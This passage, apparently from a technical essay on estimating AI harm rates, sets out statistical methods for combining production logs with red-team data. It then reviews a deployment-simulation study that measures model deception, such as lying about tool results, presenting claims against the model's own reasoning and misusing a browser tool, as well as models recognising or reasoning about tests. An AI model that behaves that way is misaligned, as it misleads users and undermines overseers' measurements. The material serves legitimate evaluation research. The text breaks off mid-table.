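Meng applies this to the 2016 US presidential election, and roughly guesses that the many surveys published in the last weeks before the vote might together have reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. To find a realistic ρ, Meng compares a large online survey with the actual results in each state, and gets about −0.005 for stated support for Donald Trump. In a tied race with a 1% sample, this correlation arises if about 0.95% of Trump's supporters report their choice, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. Trump's share of the sample is then 47.5% instead of 50%.

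With f at 0.01, the effective sample size is about 400, which means the 2.3 million answers would have the same mean squared error as a simple random sample of 400. The margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. Treating the 2.3 million answers as a simple random sample would give a margin of 0.06 points.

The same arithmetic applies to production logs. Suppose half of all live traffic is eligible for sampling and has a harm rate of 7 per 100,000, while the other half has a rate of 14. The overall rate is 10.5, so even a perfect count of the eligible half is too low by 3.5. The correlation between eligibility and harm is only −0.0034, yet the whole eligible half estimates the overall rate about as accurately as 86,000 responses drawn at random from all traffic. A developer who labelled 1.4 million eligible responses would report a 95% interval from about 5.6 to 8.4, which does not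 contain 10.5.

Nobody can estimate ρ from the sample alone, because the sample contains only recorded cases. An election eventually supplies the true total, but there is no such count for Temporary Chats and other excluded traffic unless the developer finds a way to label some of it.

### How much bias cancels the gain

In the three-group example, adding 2,000 red-team cases to each of the two riskier groups cut the variance from 7.0 to 1.55 (in squared units of 1 per 100,000). Suppose that red-team prompts in the high-risk group produce harm 10% of the time, twice the live rate of 5%, and nothing else changes. Pooling the group's 100 live labels (about 5 harmful) with its 2,000 red-team labels (about 200 harmful) gives a rate of 205 in 2,100, or 9.8%. This is 4.8 percentage points above the live rate, and because the group makes up 0.1% of traffic, it biases the overall estimate upward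 by 4.8 per 100,000.

The squared bias is 22.7 and the variance is 1.7, so the mean squared error is 24.4, about 3.5 times the logs-only figure of 7.0. The table repeats the calculation for other red-team rates. All its figures are calculated from the formulas and the invented harm rates, not measured on a real model.

| Red-team rate in the high-risk group | Average estimate per 100,000 (true rate 7.0) | Variance | Mean squared error | Compared with logs only |
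|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (half the live rate) | 4.6 | 1.4 | 7.1 | 1.0 times |
| 5% (equal) | 7.0 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.2 times |
| 6% (1.2 times) | 7.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.4 times |
| 7.5% (1.5 times) | 9.4 | 1.65 | 7.3 | 1.05 times |
| 10% (twice) | 11.8 | 1.7 | 24.4 | 3.5 times |
| 15% (three times) | 16.5 | 1.9 | 92.6 | 13 times |

The variance is at least 70% below the logs-only figure in every row, but accuracy improves only when the bias is small. The gain in accuracy disappears once the red-team rate rises to just under 1.5 times the live rate or falls to about half of it.

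The developer can see the combined estimate's variance but not its bias. With a red-team rate of 10%, a typical estimate is 11.8 with a 95% interval from about 9.2 to 14.3, and such intervals contain the true rate only about 5% of the time. Even at the break-even point, where the combined and logs-only estimates have the same mean squared error, the combined estimate's interval contains the true rate only slightly more than half the time.

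Nobody has published the comparison that would show whether a real red-team set is off by a factor of 1.5 or more within a prompt group. The selection formula suggests it easily could be. If the developer keeps each high-risk live prompt after it produces one harmful response, the rerun rate reaches 1.5 times the live rate when ρ is only 0.026.

The margin is even smaller against a better logs-only estimate. Using Neyman allocation to choose the 100,000 live prompts to label from 10 million gave a variance of 1.34, and adding the red-team cases lowered it only to 1.29. A red-team rate about 14% above the live rate in the high-risk group is enough to cancel that improvement.

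### Lohr's condition

Lohr gives a general version of the break-even point, based on earlier work by Elliott and Haviland. Combining the sources does more harm than good when

E² > (1 + α) / [(1 − α) · n_A · p_B]

The symbols have these meanings:

- E is the bias of the partial source's average, divided by the standard deviation of the outcome within the group.
- α is the weight on the random sample's own estimate for the part of the population that both sources cover.
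- n_A is the size of the random sample from the whole population.
- p_B is the share of the population that the partial source covers.

The condition comes from comparing the error of the random sample alone with the error of the combined estimate. With the random sample alone, the variance for the overlap is σ²/(n_A · p_B), because about n_A · p_B of its cases fall there. The combined estimate multiplies this variance by α² and adds a squared bias of (1 − α)² · E² · σ². Setting the two errors equal and solving for E² gives the formula. Lohr assumes that the partial source counts every case it covers, so it has a bias but no sampling error, and that the outcome has the same variance in every part of the population.

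For the high-risk group, n_A is 100,000 and p_B is 0.001, so there are 100 live labels. Weighting every label equally gives an α of 100/2,100, or 0.048. The right-hand side is then 0.011, so the largest tolerable E is about 0.105. A yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 5% has a standard deviation of 0.218, so the largest tolerable bias is about 2.3 percentage points. The break-even red-team rate is therefore 7.3%, or 1.46 times the live rate.

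This is close to the earlier result. The full calculation gives a slightly higher figure, 1.49, mainly because the unbiased red-team cases in the sensitive group still reduce the variance there. Lohr's assumption of equal variances is far from true for this model, but it causes little error because the comparison is within one group.

Elliott and Haviland (2007), in *Use of a web-based convenience sample to supplement a probability sample*, similarly conclude that a convenience sample from a web survey is useful only if its remaining bias is at most about 0.1 standard deviations, which is 3 percentage points for an outcome with a prevalence of 10%. This rule would be far too lenient for the overall harm rate of 7 per 100,000. The standard deviation at that rate is about 0.0084, so the rule would allow a bias of 84 per 100,000, or 12 times the harm rate itself. The rule makes sense only within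 groups where harm is fairly common.

The tolerable bias shrinks as the log grows. With a million live labels, about 1,000 of them in the high-risk group, and the same red-team set, α is one third and the largest tolerable E is 0.045. The break-even red-team rate is then about 1.2 times the live rate.

Collecting more red-team data does not help. If the red-team rate is twice the live rate, the mean squared error is about 15 with 200 red-team cases in each of the two riskier groups, 24 with 2,000 in each, and 26 with 20,000. The variance falls from 4.3 to 1.1, but the estimate gives more and more weight to the biased red-team data, so the bias approaches its full size of 5 per 100,000. The reported interval therefore narrows around the wrong value, which Meng calls the big data paradox.

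More live labels help, but they are scarce in the cases where red-team data seemed most useful. Elliott and Haviland recommend a random sample of at least 1,000 to 10,000 cases to estimate the other source's bias. The high-risk group has 100 cases, five of them with harmful responses, so the developer could not rule out a live rate of 10%.

Lohr's condition also explains why this is hard to escape. When α is small, the tolerable bias is only about one standard error of the live rate, but a bias must be nearly three standard errors for a developer to have an 80% chance of detecting it. About 650 live labels in the high-risk group would be enough to detect a bias of 2.4 percentage points. But that many labels also make the logs-only estimate more precise, so a bias of about 1 point is enough to make the combined estimate worse than the logs-only one.

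## Ways to limit the damage from a biased source

A developer who suspects that red-team prompts produce harm more often than live ones may still want to use them. Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they have both a randomised trial, which gives an unbiased but noisy estimate, and a much larger set of patient records, which gives a precise estimate that may be wrong. Labelled live traffic corresponds to the trial, and the red-team set to the patient records.

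Most of the examples below use the high-risk group from the three-group example. This group has 100 live labels and a true harm rate of 5%, and it contributes 5 of the 7 harmful responses per 100,000 overall. Estimating that contribution from the live labels alone gives a mean squared error of 4.75. Unless stated otherwise, the red-team set is so large that the developer knows its harm rate exactly.

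### Testing before pooling

As a precaution, the developer can compare the red-team and production rates and pool the data only if they agree. For example, the developer could refuse to pool if the number of harmful outputs in the production logs is so low or so high that it would have less than a 2.5% chance of occurring at the red-team rate. With a red-team set this large, pooling means adopting the red-team rate.

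If the red-team rate is 10%, twice the live rate, the developer will refuse only when four or fewer of the 100 live responses are harmful (or at least 17, which practically never happens). The chance of this is 44%, so the test misses a twofold difference more often than not. It detects the difference only 12% of the time when the red-team rate is 7.5%, roughly the break-even point from the previous section, and 87% of the time when the rate is 15%.

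Even when the test detects the bias, the estimate is too low on average. The developer falls back on the live labels only when they happen to contain few harmful responses, so the estimate in those cases averages 3 per 100,000 instead of 5. In all other cases it averages 10. The overall mean squared error is 16.2, more than three times that of the live labels alone. The error is only 0.65 if the two rates are equal, but then there is no bias to detect.

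Armstrong, Kline and Sun found the same pattern in *Adapting to Misspecification* (2023), in a study of how newspapers affect voter turnout. One method, which could be biased, estimated that an additional newspaper raises turnout by 0.26 percentage points (standard error 0.09). A more robust method estimated 0.43 points (standard error 0.14). At a moderate bias, testing for bias before choosing a method gives a mean squared error 75% higher than using the robust method alone. The increase is larger in the harm-rate example because the red-team rate is much more precise than the live rate, and so more tempting to use.

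### Weighting by estimated error

Instead of choosing one source, the developer can give the red-team rate a weight that falls as the two rates move apart. If the sources are independent, the weight that minimises the mean squared error is

λ = V_live / (b² + V_live + V_red)

where b is the bias of the red-team estimate and V_live and V_red are the two variances. Nobody knows b, so Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, replace b² with the squared difference between the two estimates.

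In the example, V_live is 4.75 and V_red is zero. If 5 of the 100 live responses are harmful and the red-team rate is 10%, that rate gets a weight of 4.75/29.75, or 16%, and the estimate is 5.8 per 100,000. But the method goes wrong when chance pushes the live rate towards the red-team rate. If 8 live responses happen to be harmful, the two rates look similar, so the weight rises to 54% and the estimate to 9.1.

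On average, the method still performs much better than the test. Its mean squared error is 2.2 when the rates are equal, 5.6 when the red-team rate is twice the live rate, and 4.9 when it is five times the live rate. The method is more accurate than the live labels alone until the red-team rate reaches about 1.7 times the live rate. These figures assume that the developer knows V_live, but in practice the developer also has to estimate it from a handful of harmful responses.

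Oberst and colleagues prove that if the variances are known and the sources are independent, the combined estimate's mean squared error is never more than 2.25 times that of the unbiased estimate, whatever the bias. They also explain why no method for estimating a single quantity can be more accurate than the unbiased estimate for every possible bias. The difference between the biased and unbiased estimates contains the noise of both, so it measures the bias no more precisely than the unbiased source measures the quantity itself. In the example, even the best fixed weight, calculated from the true bias of 5, would reduce the error only from 4.75 to 4.0.

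In one of the paper's simulations, where both sources had the same variance, combining them stopped helping once the bias reached about two standard errors of the unbiased estimate. The paper recommends simulating a realistic case before combining sources, and does so for a blood-pressure trial with 9,361 patients and a set of simulated patient records about ten times as large. The method tolerated slightly less bias as the number of records grew.

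Armstrong and colleagues compare each method's error with that of an "oracle" who knows the largest possible bias, and look for the method with the smallest worst-case ratio between the two. A simple rule nearly achieves this. If the two estimates are within a certain distance of each other, the rule uses the precise one. Otherwise, it moves the unbiased estimate towards the precise one by that distance. For the newspaper study, the distance is 0.64 standard errors of the difference, or about 0.07 percentage points, so the estimate is 0.36. A conventional test would have found no significant difference between the two estimates, which would have led to using the precise one, 0.26.

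In that setting, the adaptive methods have a mean squared error 40% to 41% below that of the unbiased estimate when there is no bias, and 29% to 39% above it when the bias is large. Unlike the weighting formula, they keep adjusting the estimate even when the bias is obvious, so their error stays above that of the unbiased estimate.

A developer who wants many group rates instead of one overall rate can get a stronger guarantee. Rosenman, Basse and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators*, move all the groups' unbiased estimates towards the biased ones by a common fraction:

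fraction = Σ d_g · V_g / Σ d_g · (difference in group g)²

Here V_g is the variance of the unbiased estimate in group g, and d_g is the weight the analyst gives to accuracy in that group. However large the bias, the method has a lower total error than the unbiased estimates if no group accounts for more than a quarter of Σ d_g · V_g. The proof assumes that the unbiased estimates are approximately normal and that their variances are known.

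The three-group example cannot meet this condition, both because the condition requires at least four groups and because the example's high-risk group accounts for about 70% of the variance. The guarantee also covers the sum of the squared errors over the groups, so one group's estimate can get worse while the total improves. It does not cover the overall harm rate, because errors in the same direction add up when the developer averages the groups. The guarantee would suit a developer who publishes separate rates for 20 categories of harm, each estimated with similar precision. When Oberst and colleagues applied the same kind of weight, without capping it at 1, to a single quantity in a simulation, it never beat the unbiased estimate.

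### Dropping sources that do not transfer

A developer may have several red-team sets, some of them representative of live traffic and others not. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Semiparametric Efficient Fusion of Individual Data and Summary Statistics*, propose an adaptive estimator that gradually reduces the influence of each outside figure as it moves away from the corresponding internal one. The influence of figure j is multiplied by

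max(0, 1 − κ · |difference_j|⁴)

where κ grows with the square root of the internal sample size. A figure that differs enough from the internal data gets no weight at all. Hu and colleagues choose the constant in κ by cross-validation, which means trying several values on different parts of the data.

In large samples, this estimator performs as well as one that knows in advance which outside figures are transferable. This result depends on treating the bias as fixed while the sample grows, so that every bias eventually becomes obvious. But at any actual sample size, some biases are about as large as the standard error, too small to detect reliably but large enough to matter.

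Hu and colleagues tested such a case with 500 internal and 2,000 external observations. Combining the data still gave a lower mean squared error than using the internal data alone, but the 95% confidence intervals for the two coefficients contained the true values only about 90% and 86% of the time. To correct this, they calculated the interval under several plausible values of the bias and kept the most cautious limits. Coverage rose to about 96% and 94%, and the intervals were still 14% to 17% narrower than with internal data alone. When the bias was large, however, the corrected interval for one coefficient was 15% wider than with internal data alone.

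Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021), in *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data*, consider the worst case over all biases up to some limit. Apart from constant factors, the best strategy is to pool the sources if the limit is below the standard error of the unbiased estimate, and to use the unbiased source alone if it is above. They show that an estimate can come close to this performance without knowing the limit, but a confidence interval generally cannot. An interval that has to stay valid for biases up to a given limit can't be much shorter when the actual bias is smaller.

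The constant factors matter in practice. In one simulation, Chen and colleagues combined a trial of about 250 people with 10,000 observational records. When the bias was close to zero, the trial alone had 28 times the mean squared error of an oracle estimate given the bias, while their adaptive estimate had about 3 to 4 times the oracle's error. When the bias was large, the adaptive estimate had two to three times the error of the trial alone.

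*Efficient estimation and data fusion under general semiparametric restrictions* (Li, 2024) states that, with no assumption about the bias, outcomes from the biased source typically cannot improve the large-sample precision of any well-behaved estimator.

The labels can be useful under a weaker assumption than full transfer. One of Li's examples is a data set where the chance of inclusion depends only on the outcome. Testers might keep every harmful response but only a random tenth of the harmless ones. If two kinds of prompt have true harm rates of 1% and 5%, their recorded rates will be 9.2% and 34.5%. Both are far too high, but the odds of harm are still 5.2 times as high for the second kind as for the first. The developer can learn this ratio from the red-team set and use the logs to set the overall level. The assumption fails if testers also prefer certain prompts, which they usually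 do.

### Stating a limit on the bias

If the developer cannot determine the bias from the data, they can state how large it might be and widen the interval to allow for it. Chen and colleagues calculate the usual interval from the pooled data and extend it at both ends by the largest bias they consider possible. If this maximum exceeds the standard error of the unbiased estimate, they use only the unbiased source.

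Suppose the developer believes that red-team rates are at most twice the live rates. In the high-risk group, 200 of 2,000 red-team responses (10%) are harmful, so the live rate could be as low as 5%, and the bias could be as large as 5 percentage points. The standard error of the live rate is only 2.2 points, so under Chen and colleagues' rule the developer should ignore the red-team set.

A developer who also assumes the direction of the bias can do slightly better. If testers' prompts are never easier for the model than users' prompts, the live rate is between 5% and 10%, and the group contributes between 5 and 10 harmful responses per 100,000. The other two groups add about 2, with a standard error of 1.15. These figures include the red-team cases for sensitive prompts, which are assumed to be unbiased. The overall rate is therefore between 7 and 12 per 100,000 before allowing for sampling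 error. Extending both ends by 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from 4.6 to 14.6.

A typical logs-only interval runs from 1.8 to 12.2. The new interval is only 4% narrower, because allowing for bias removes nearly all the precision that the red-team cases added. The ordinary combined interval from the previous section, about 9.2 to 14.3, is half as wide as the logs-only interval but usually misses the true rate of 7.

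A tighter limit narrows the interval more. If the developer can defend a limit of 1.2 times and the red-team rate is 6%, the interval runs from 4.6 to 10.5, 43% narrower than the logs-only interval. But the result depends on the limit being right. If the developer assumes a limit of two and the red-team rate is really three times the live rate, the interval contains the true rate slightly less than half the time. Armstrong and colleagues similarly warn that the error of estimates designed around a stated limit grows rapidly once the true bias exceeds that limit.

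The assumed direction of the bias can also be wrong. For GPT-5.4 on extremism, the test rate was zero but the live rate was above zero. Evidence for a limit on the bias has to come from outside the current data, for example from an earlier period when the developer labelled enough live high-risk responses to compare the rates. Without such evidence, the developer can report the interval under several limits and let readers choose.

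### Using red-team results to decide what to label

The developer can also keep red-team labels out of the estimate and use them only to decide which live responses to label. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for the unequal chances of selection, so a misleading red-team result makes the sample less efficient but does not bias the estimate.

Using a biased red-team rate only to decide how many labels each group gets adds little error. In the full three-group example, with 10 million logged prompts and 100,000 labels to divide between the groups, Neyman allocation with the correct harm rates gives a variance of 1.34 for the overall rate. If the developer instead uses a red-team rate for the high-risk group that is twice the live rate, that group gets about 8,000 labels instead of 6,000, and the variance rises to 1.35. The variance is 1.36 if the red-team rate is three times the live rate,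 and 1.45 if it is a tenth of the live rate. By comparison, pooling the same red-team data at twice the live rate gave a mean squared error of 24.4.

The error has little effect because the number of labels depends roughly on the square root of the rate, and the variance changes slowly near the best split. The red-team set contains no ordinary prompts, so the developer cannot use it to estimate a rate for them and still has to set a generous minimum for them.

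Another option is to train a predictor of harm on the red-team results and correct its estimates using a random sample of labelled live responses. If the predictor gives twice the true rate of harm in the high-risk group, it also does so on the labelled responses from that group. Comparing its predictions with those labels measures the error, so the correction removes the bias.

In the three-group example, this method gains very little. With 100,000 uniformly drawn labels, a predictor that knows every group's true rate lowers the variance from 7.0 to 6.7. One that doubles the high-risk group's rate gives 7.0, the same as no predictor, and one that triples it gives 7.8. A predictor would have to distinguish harmful from harmless responses within the high-risk group to help much more. Chen and colleagues mention earlier work that used observational data only to improve predictions for a randomised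 trial, and they think this falls short of the data's full potential. That is true when the bias is small, but the method stays valid even when the bias is large.

### How the methods compare

The next table shows how the five methods perform as the red-team rate in the high-risk group moves away from the live rate of 5%. A negative figure means the method did better than using live labels alone.

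| Method | Equal rates | Red-team rate 1.2 times live | Twice | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, then pool | −86% | −61% | +241% | 0% |
| Weight by estimated error | −53% | −46% | +18% | +3% |
| Adaptive fusion | −65% | −49% | +68% | 0% |
| Interval with a limit of twice the live rate | −30% | −25% | −4% | misses the true rate |
| Red-team results guide the labelling | −81% | −81% | −81% | −80% |

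The figures come from the formulas and invented rates above. The top three rows show the change in mean squared error for the high-risk group's contribution, with 100 live labels. The fourth shows the change in interval width for the overall rate, and the last shows the change in the variance of the overall estimate compared with a uniform sample of 100,000. For adaptive fusion, κ is set so that the red-team rate has no influence once it differs from the live rate by two standard errors.

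Guiding the labelling gives the largest gain in every column except the first, where testing before pooling does slightly better. But most of that gain comes from oversampling the riskier groups, which the developer could do without red-team data, since the rough split described earlier gave a variance of 1.37. Red-team results help most when they reveal a risky kind of prompt that the developer had grouped with ordinary traffic.

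This method also needs a log with unlabelled high-risk prompts. If no such prompts remain, weighting by estimated error is the safest way to use the red-team labels, because it roughly halves the error when the bias is small and adds comparatively little error otherwise. The developer should still report the interval from the live labels alone, unless outside evidence limits how large the bias can be.

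## What tests against real production data show

The comparisons so far use invented harm rates. No published test on real traffic includes a combined estimate, but Williams and colleagues compared two forecasts of the same live rates, one from ordinary logged conversations and the other from adversarial test scores. The forecast from logged conversations was more accurate in most categories, and averaging it with the other forecast would have made it less accurate.

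### Rerunning logged conversations with a new model

Their method, called deployment simulation, estimates how often a new model will misbehave before anyone has used it:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
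4. Have a judge label every response for each known category. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

In the formula θ = Σ p(x) · q(x), the mix of prompts p(x) comes from the old model's logs and the harm probability q(x) comes from the new model. The forecast is therefore right on average if users send both models the same mix of prompts and the test environment matches the live product. The method replaces only one response per conversation, so the earlier turns still come from the old model. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

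The 1.3 million conversations were selected with the exclusions described earlier. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, from two weeks in March 2026, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Eleven of the 20 categories cover disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to work in the background. In production, GPT-5.4's least frequent category was stating in its reasoning that it was being tested, at 2.2 per 100,000 responses. Its most frequent was presenting information as true when its reasoning indicated otherwise, at 322 per 100,000.

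### The scoring rule and the preregistration

Williams and colleagues preregistered a prediction that simulation would beat two other forecasts for GPT-5.4. One reused GPT-5.2's rate in production. The other used OpenAI's challenging prompts and covered only nine categories of disallowed content.

If a forecast is p and the judge flags K of N live responses, the score is

score = −[K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)] / N

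A lower score is better, and forecasting the true rate gives the lowest score on average. For rare harm, forecasting half the true rate θ raises the score by about 0.19 · θ, and forecasting twice the rate raises it by about 0.31 · θ. A twofold error in a category with 300 cases per 100,000 therefore adds 100 times as much to the score as the same error in a category with 3, and the common categories dominate the average. The paper also reports the factor by which each forecast was too high or too low, which gives rare and common categories equal weight.

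The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. It later found two mistakes that had both favoured simulation. One was in how it calculated the adversarial forecast, and the other was a GPT-5.2 live rate entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

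| Forecasts | Simulation beat the adversarial forecast | p-value | Simulation beat the previous rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 | 7 of 9 categories | 0.13 | 11 of 20 categories | 0.64 |
| April 20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 | 12 of 20 | 0.20 |
| Corrected | 6 of 9 | 0.047 | 11 of 20 | 0.66 |

The p-values come from a sign-flip test, which takes the difference in score for each category, reverses the signs in every possible combination, and counts how often the average favours simulation at least as strongly as the observed average. In the corrected analysis, 24 of the 512 combinations for nine categories did so. According to the paper, this result should not be called confirmatory because the team made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The test also treats the categories as independent, although they share one model, one set of users and one simulation.

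### From adversarial scores to live rates

The adversarial forecast is the closest published link between test results and live harm rates. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted a line to the results of the three earlier models:

log(live rate) = α · log(test failure rate) + β

They then put GPT-5.4's test failure rate into the formula. This does not require the transfer assumption, because β accounts for the gap between the test and production rates, however large. But it assumes that the relation between the two rates stays the same from one model to the next, and three points are very few for estimating a slope and an intercept.

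Suppose prompts like those in the test cause a fraction φ of all live harm, the live failure rate on them moves in proportion to the test failure rate, and nothing else changes. A 1% rise in the test failure rate then raises the overall live harm rate by about φ%, so the slope α should lie between 0 and 1. Refitting the lines to the paper's rounded figures gives slopes of 0.1 to 0.8 in six categories, but about −0.6 for violent wrongdoing and −1.0 for sexual content. A negative slope means that models with worse test scores had lower live harm rates. With three models, this could easily be chance, or users may have changed what they asked for.

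The negative slope for sexual content produced a bad forecast. GPT-5.4 failed 6.7% of the challenging prompts in this category, up from 3.9% for GPT-5.2. Because the slope was negative, the live rate was forecast to fall from 88.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 53.9 for GPT-5.4. It actually rose to 110.2, in the same direction as the raw test failure rate.

Test scores of zero caused the largest errors. Since zero has no logarithm, the team used (K + ½)/(N + 1) as the failure rate for K failures on N prompts. Every model had zero failures on extremism, so these adjusted rates could differ only if the number of prompts did. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 0.1 per 100,000, but the live rate was 4.6. On non-violent wrongdoing, the test failure rate fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 to zero for GPT-5.4. The forecast was therefore 0.7 per 100,000, but the live rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4. Once a model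 passes every prompt in a test, its score can no longer show changes in how it handles other prompts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three successive releases, the live rate in the nine categories of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts did so in seven. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism, where the scores tied at zero each time. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, simulation was right eight times and the challenging prompts nine times, hardly better than guessing.

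The forecast rates were also fairly close to the live ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the study, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. Across 60 pairs of forecast and live rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. However, some categories are always far more common than others, so a forecaster who knew only the usual rate in each category would also get a high correlation.

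Simulation was about as accurate as reusing the previous model's rate. It had the smaller error in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The published figures give a geometric mean error factor of 1.75 for simulation and 1.80 for the previous rate. Simulation did better mainly in categories where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which a developer cannot identify in advance. It had the smaller error in 8 of those 11 categories, but in only 3 of the other 9.

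The overall comparison depends on a few categories. GPT-5.2 lied about tools in 65 of every 100,000 responses. Simulation forecast that this rate would rise to 198 for GPT-5.4, and the live rate was 207. For fabricated facts, simulation forecast a fall from 268 to 127 per 100,000, but the live rate rose to 322. These two results almost cancel out in the total score.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, the misuse of the browser tool described earlier. Simulation underestimated GPT-5.4's rate of 35.2 per 100,000 by a factor of 21. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 per 100,000 was a closer estimate, at about a third of the actual rate. However, simulation could have helped detect the behaviour when it first appeared, with GPT-5.1. When the team later ran its automated search on a simulation of that release, the results showed that the search would have found calculator hacking in time. The challenging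 prompts covered only disallowed content, so they could not have provided an estimate. A red-team set built around known failures likewise can't provide an estimate for a new kind of failure, whatever formula the developer uses to combine it with the logs.

### Averaging the two forecasts

The paper's nine-category results allow a rough check of whether the adversarial forecast could still have improved the simulation. The last column of the table is the equally weighted geometric mean of the two forecasts. All rates are per 100,000 responses.

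| Category | Live rate | Simulation | Adversarial forecast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 41.7 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 11.8 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 70.5 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
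| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 19.4 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 21.6 |
| **Typical error (factor)** | – | **1.48** | **2.94** | **2.07** |

The average is better than simulation only for harassment, self-harm and violence. Its typical error is 2.07, against 1.48 for simulation alone. Without extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.4's test score was zero, the three typical errors are 1.37, 1.55 and 1.46, and simulation alone still has the lowest. Giving the adversarial forecast any weight above zero increases the typical error if the weight is the same in every category.

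Averaging works best when two forecasts err in opposite directions, but these erred in the same direction in seven of the nine categories compared. Both were too low in six categories and too high in one. The six were the only ones in which the live rate rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. One possible reason is that both forecasts rely on past traffic, since the simulation uses prompts from GPT-5.2's users and the line uses the live rates of earlier models. If users began to ask for more disallowed content, neither forecast would reflect it.

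GPT-5.2's live rates had a typical error of 1.63 in these nine categories, which made them a better forecast than the adversarial one. Without the two zero-score categories, the typical error is 1.45 for the live rates and 1.55 for the adversarial forecast. Using the challenging prompts in this way therefore did not improve the forecast.

This is weak evidence about the estimators described earlier, because the check covers one release and nine categories and averages two finished forecasts. A combined estimate would instead use red-team results only for the prompt groups they cover and take everything else from the logs. To test that, a developer would have to publish harm rates by prompt group for both sources, which the study does not do.

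### Errors from the environment and from the prompts

The reruns of GPT-5.4 on its own live prompts, described earlier, separate the error that comes from the test environment from the error that comes from using GPT-5.2's prompts. Let A be the simulated rate on GPT-5.2's prompts, B the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's prompts and L the live rate. Then

A / L = (A / B) · (B / L)

The first factor on the right is the error from the prompts, and the second is the error from the environment. If the environment halves the rate and the older prompts raise it by 50%, the forecast is only 25% too low, so a forecast can be good because two larger errors partly cancel. For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors.

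Red-team data cannot correct an environment error if the developer runs the red-team prompts through the same faulty setup. The logs can help, because the developer can compare the old model's known live rate with its simulated rate. In the hate category, GPT-5.2 had a simulated rate of 14.3 per 100,000 and a live rate of 17.8. Multiplying GPT-5.4's simulated rate of 25.1 by 17.8/14.3 gives about 31, which is closer to its live rate of 39. Across the nine categories, this adjustment lowers the typical error from about 1.5 to 1.4. The gain is small, and the forecasts for some categories get worse, but averaging with the adversarial forecast increased the error.

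OpenAI has since used a similar idea for its GPT-5.6 system card. It simulated both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and compared the two rates, so that errors common to both would largely cancel. Simulated and live rates for GPT-5.5 differed by a median factor of 1.2. The larger differences were mostly in rare categories, where chance could explain most of them.

Prompts also become outdated. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period before each release but later concluded that the most recent weeks might have been better, because misbehaviour rates drift while a model is in use. A red-team set reused for years has the same weakness, and nobody resamples it from current traffic.

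### Public conversations as a substitute for logs

Outside evaluators don't have production logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. The average error across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent production data. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would do better in a category were right 63.9% of the time.

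In a companion study of five models and 19 categories, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a rare one, but not to tell whether a new model is 20% safer than the old one. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to tools and long tasks. However, WildChat conversations led GPT-5.1 to show calculator hacking at a rate similar to the live one, even though the original conversations came from much older models.

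Outsiders usually cannot see a model's private reasoning, which makes some kinds of deception harder to judge. Hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error on the misalignment categories from 2.5 to 3.1 in the main study and from 3.6 to 4.0 in the companion study, which covered more models. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. They ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 flag any response it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order. This is a much stronger link between provoked and ordinary behaviour than the challenging prompts showed, but it concerns each model's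 overall ranking, not the rate of any one kind of harm. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why the rankings agree. Ordinary prompts may reveal a general tendency that also matters in serious cases, or common faults such as made-up facts may dominate the Petri scores too.

An outside evaluator could use WildChat to estimate the share of each prompt group and red-team tests to estimate the harm rates of the riskier groups. The shares would be based on years-old chats from people who had agreed to publish them. The 2.44-fold error already includes the effects of both problems, but the red-team rates would add another bias.

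### How often models recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of testing in three ways. They asked separate copies of the model whether a conversation was a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how its work would be graded or monitored.

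| Measure | Live traffic | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
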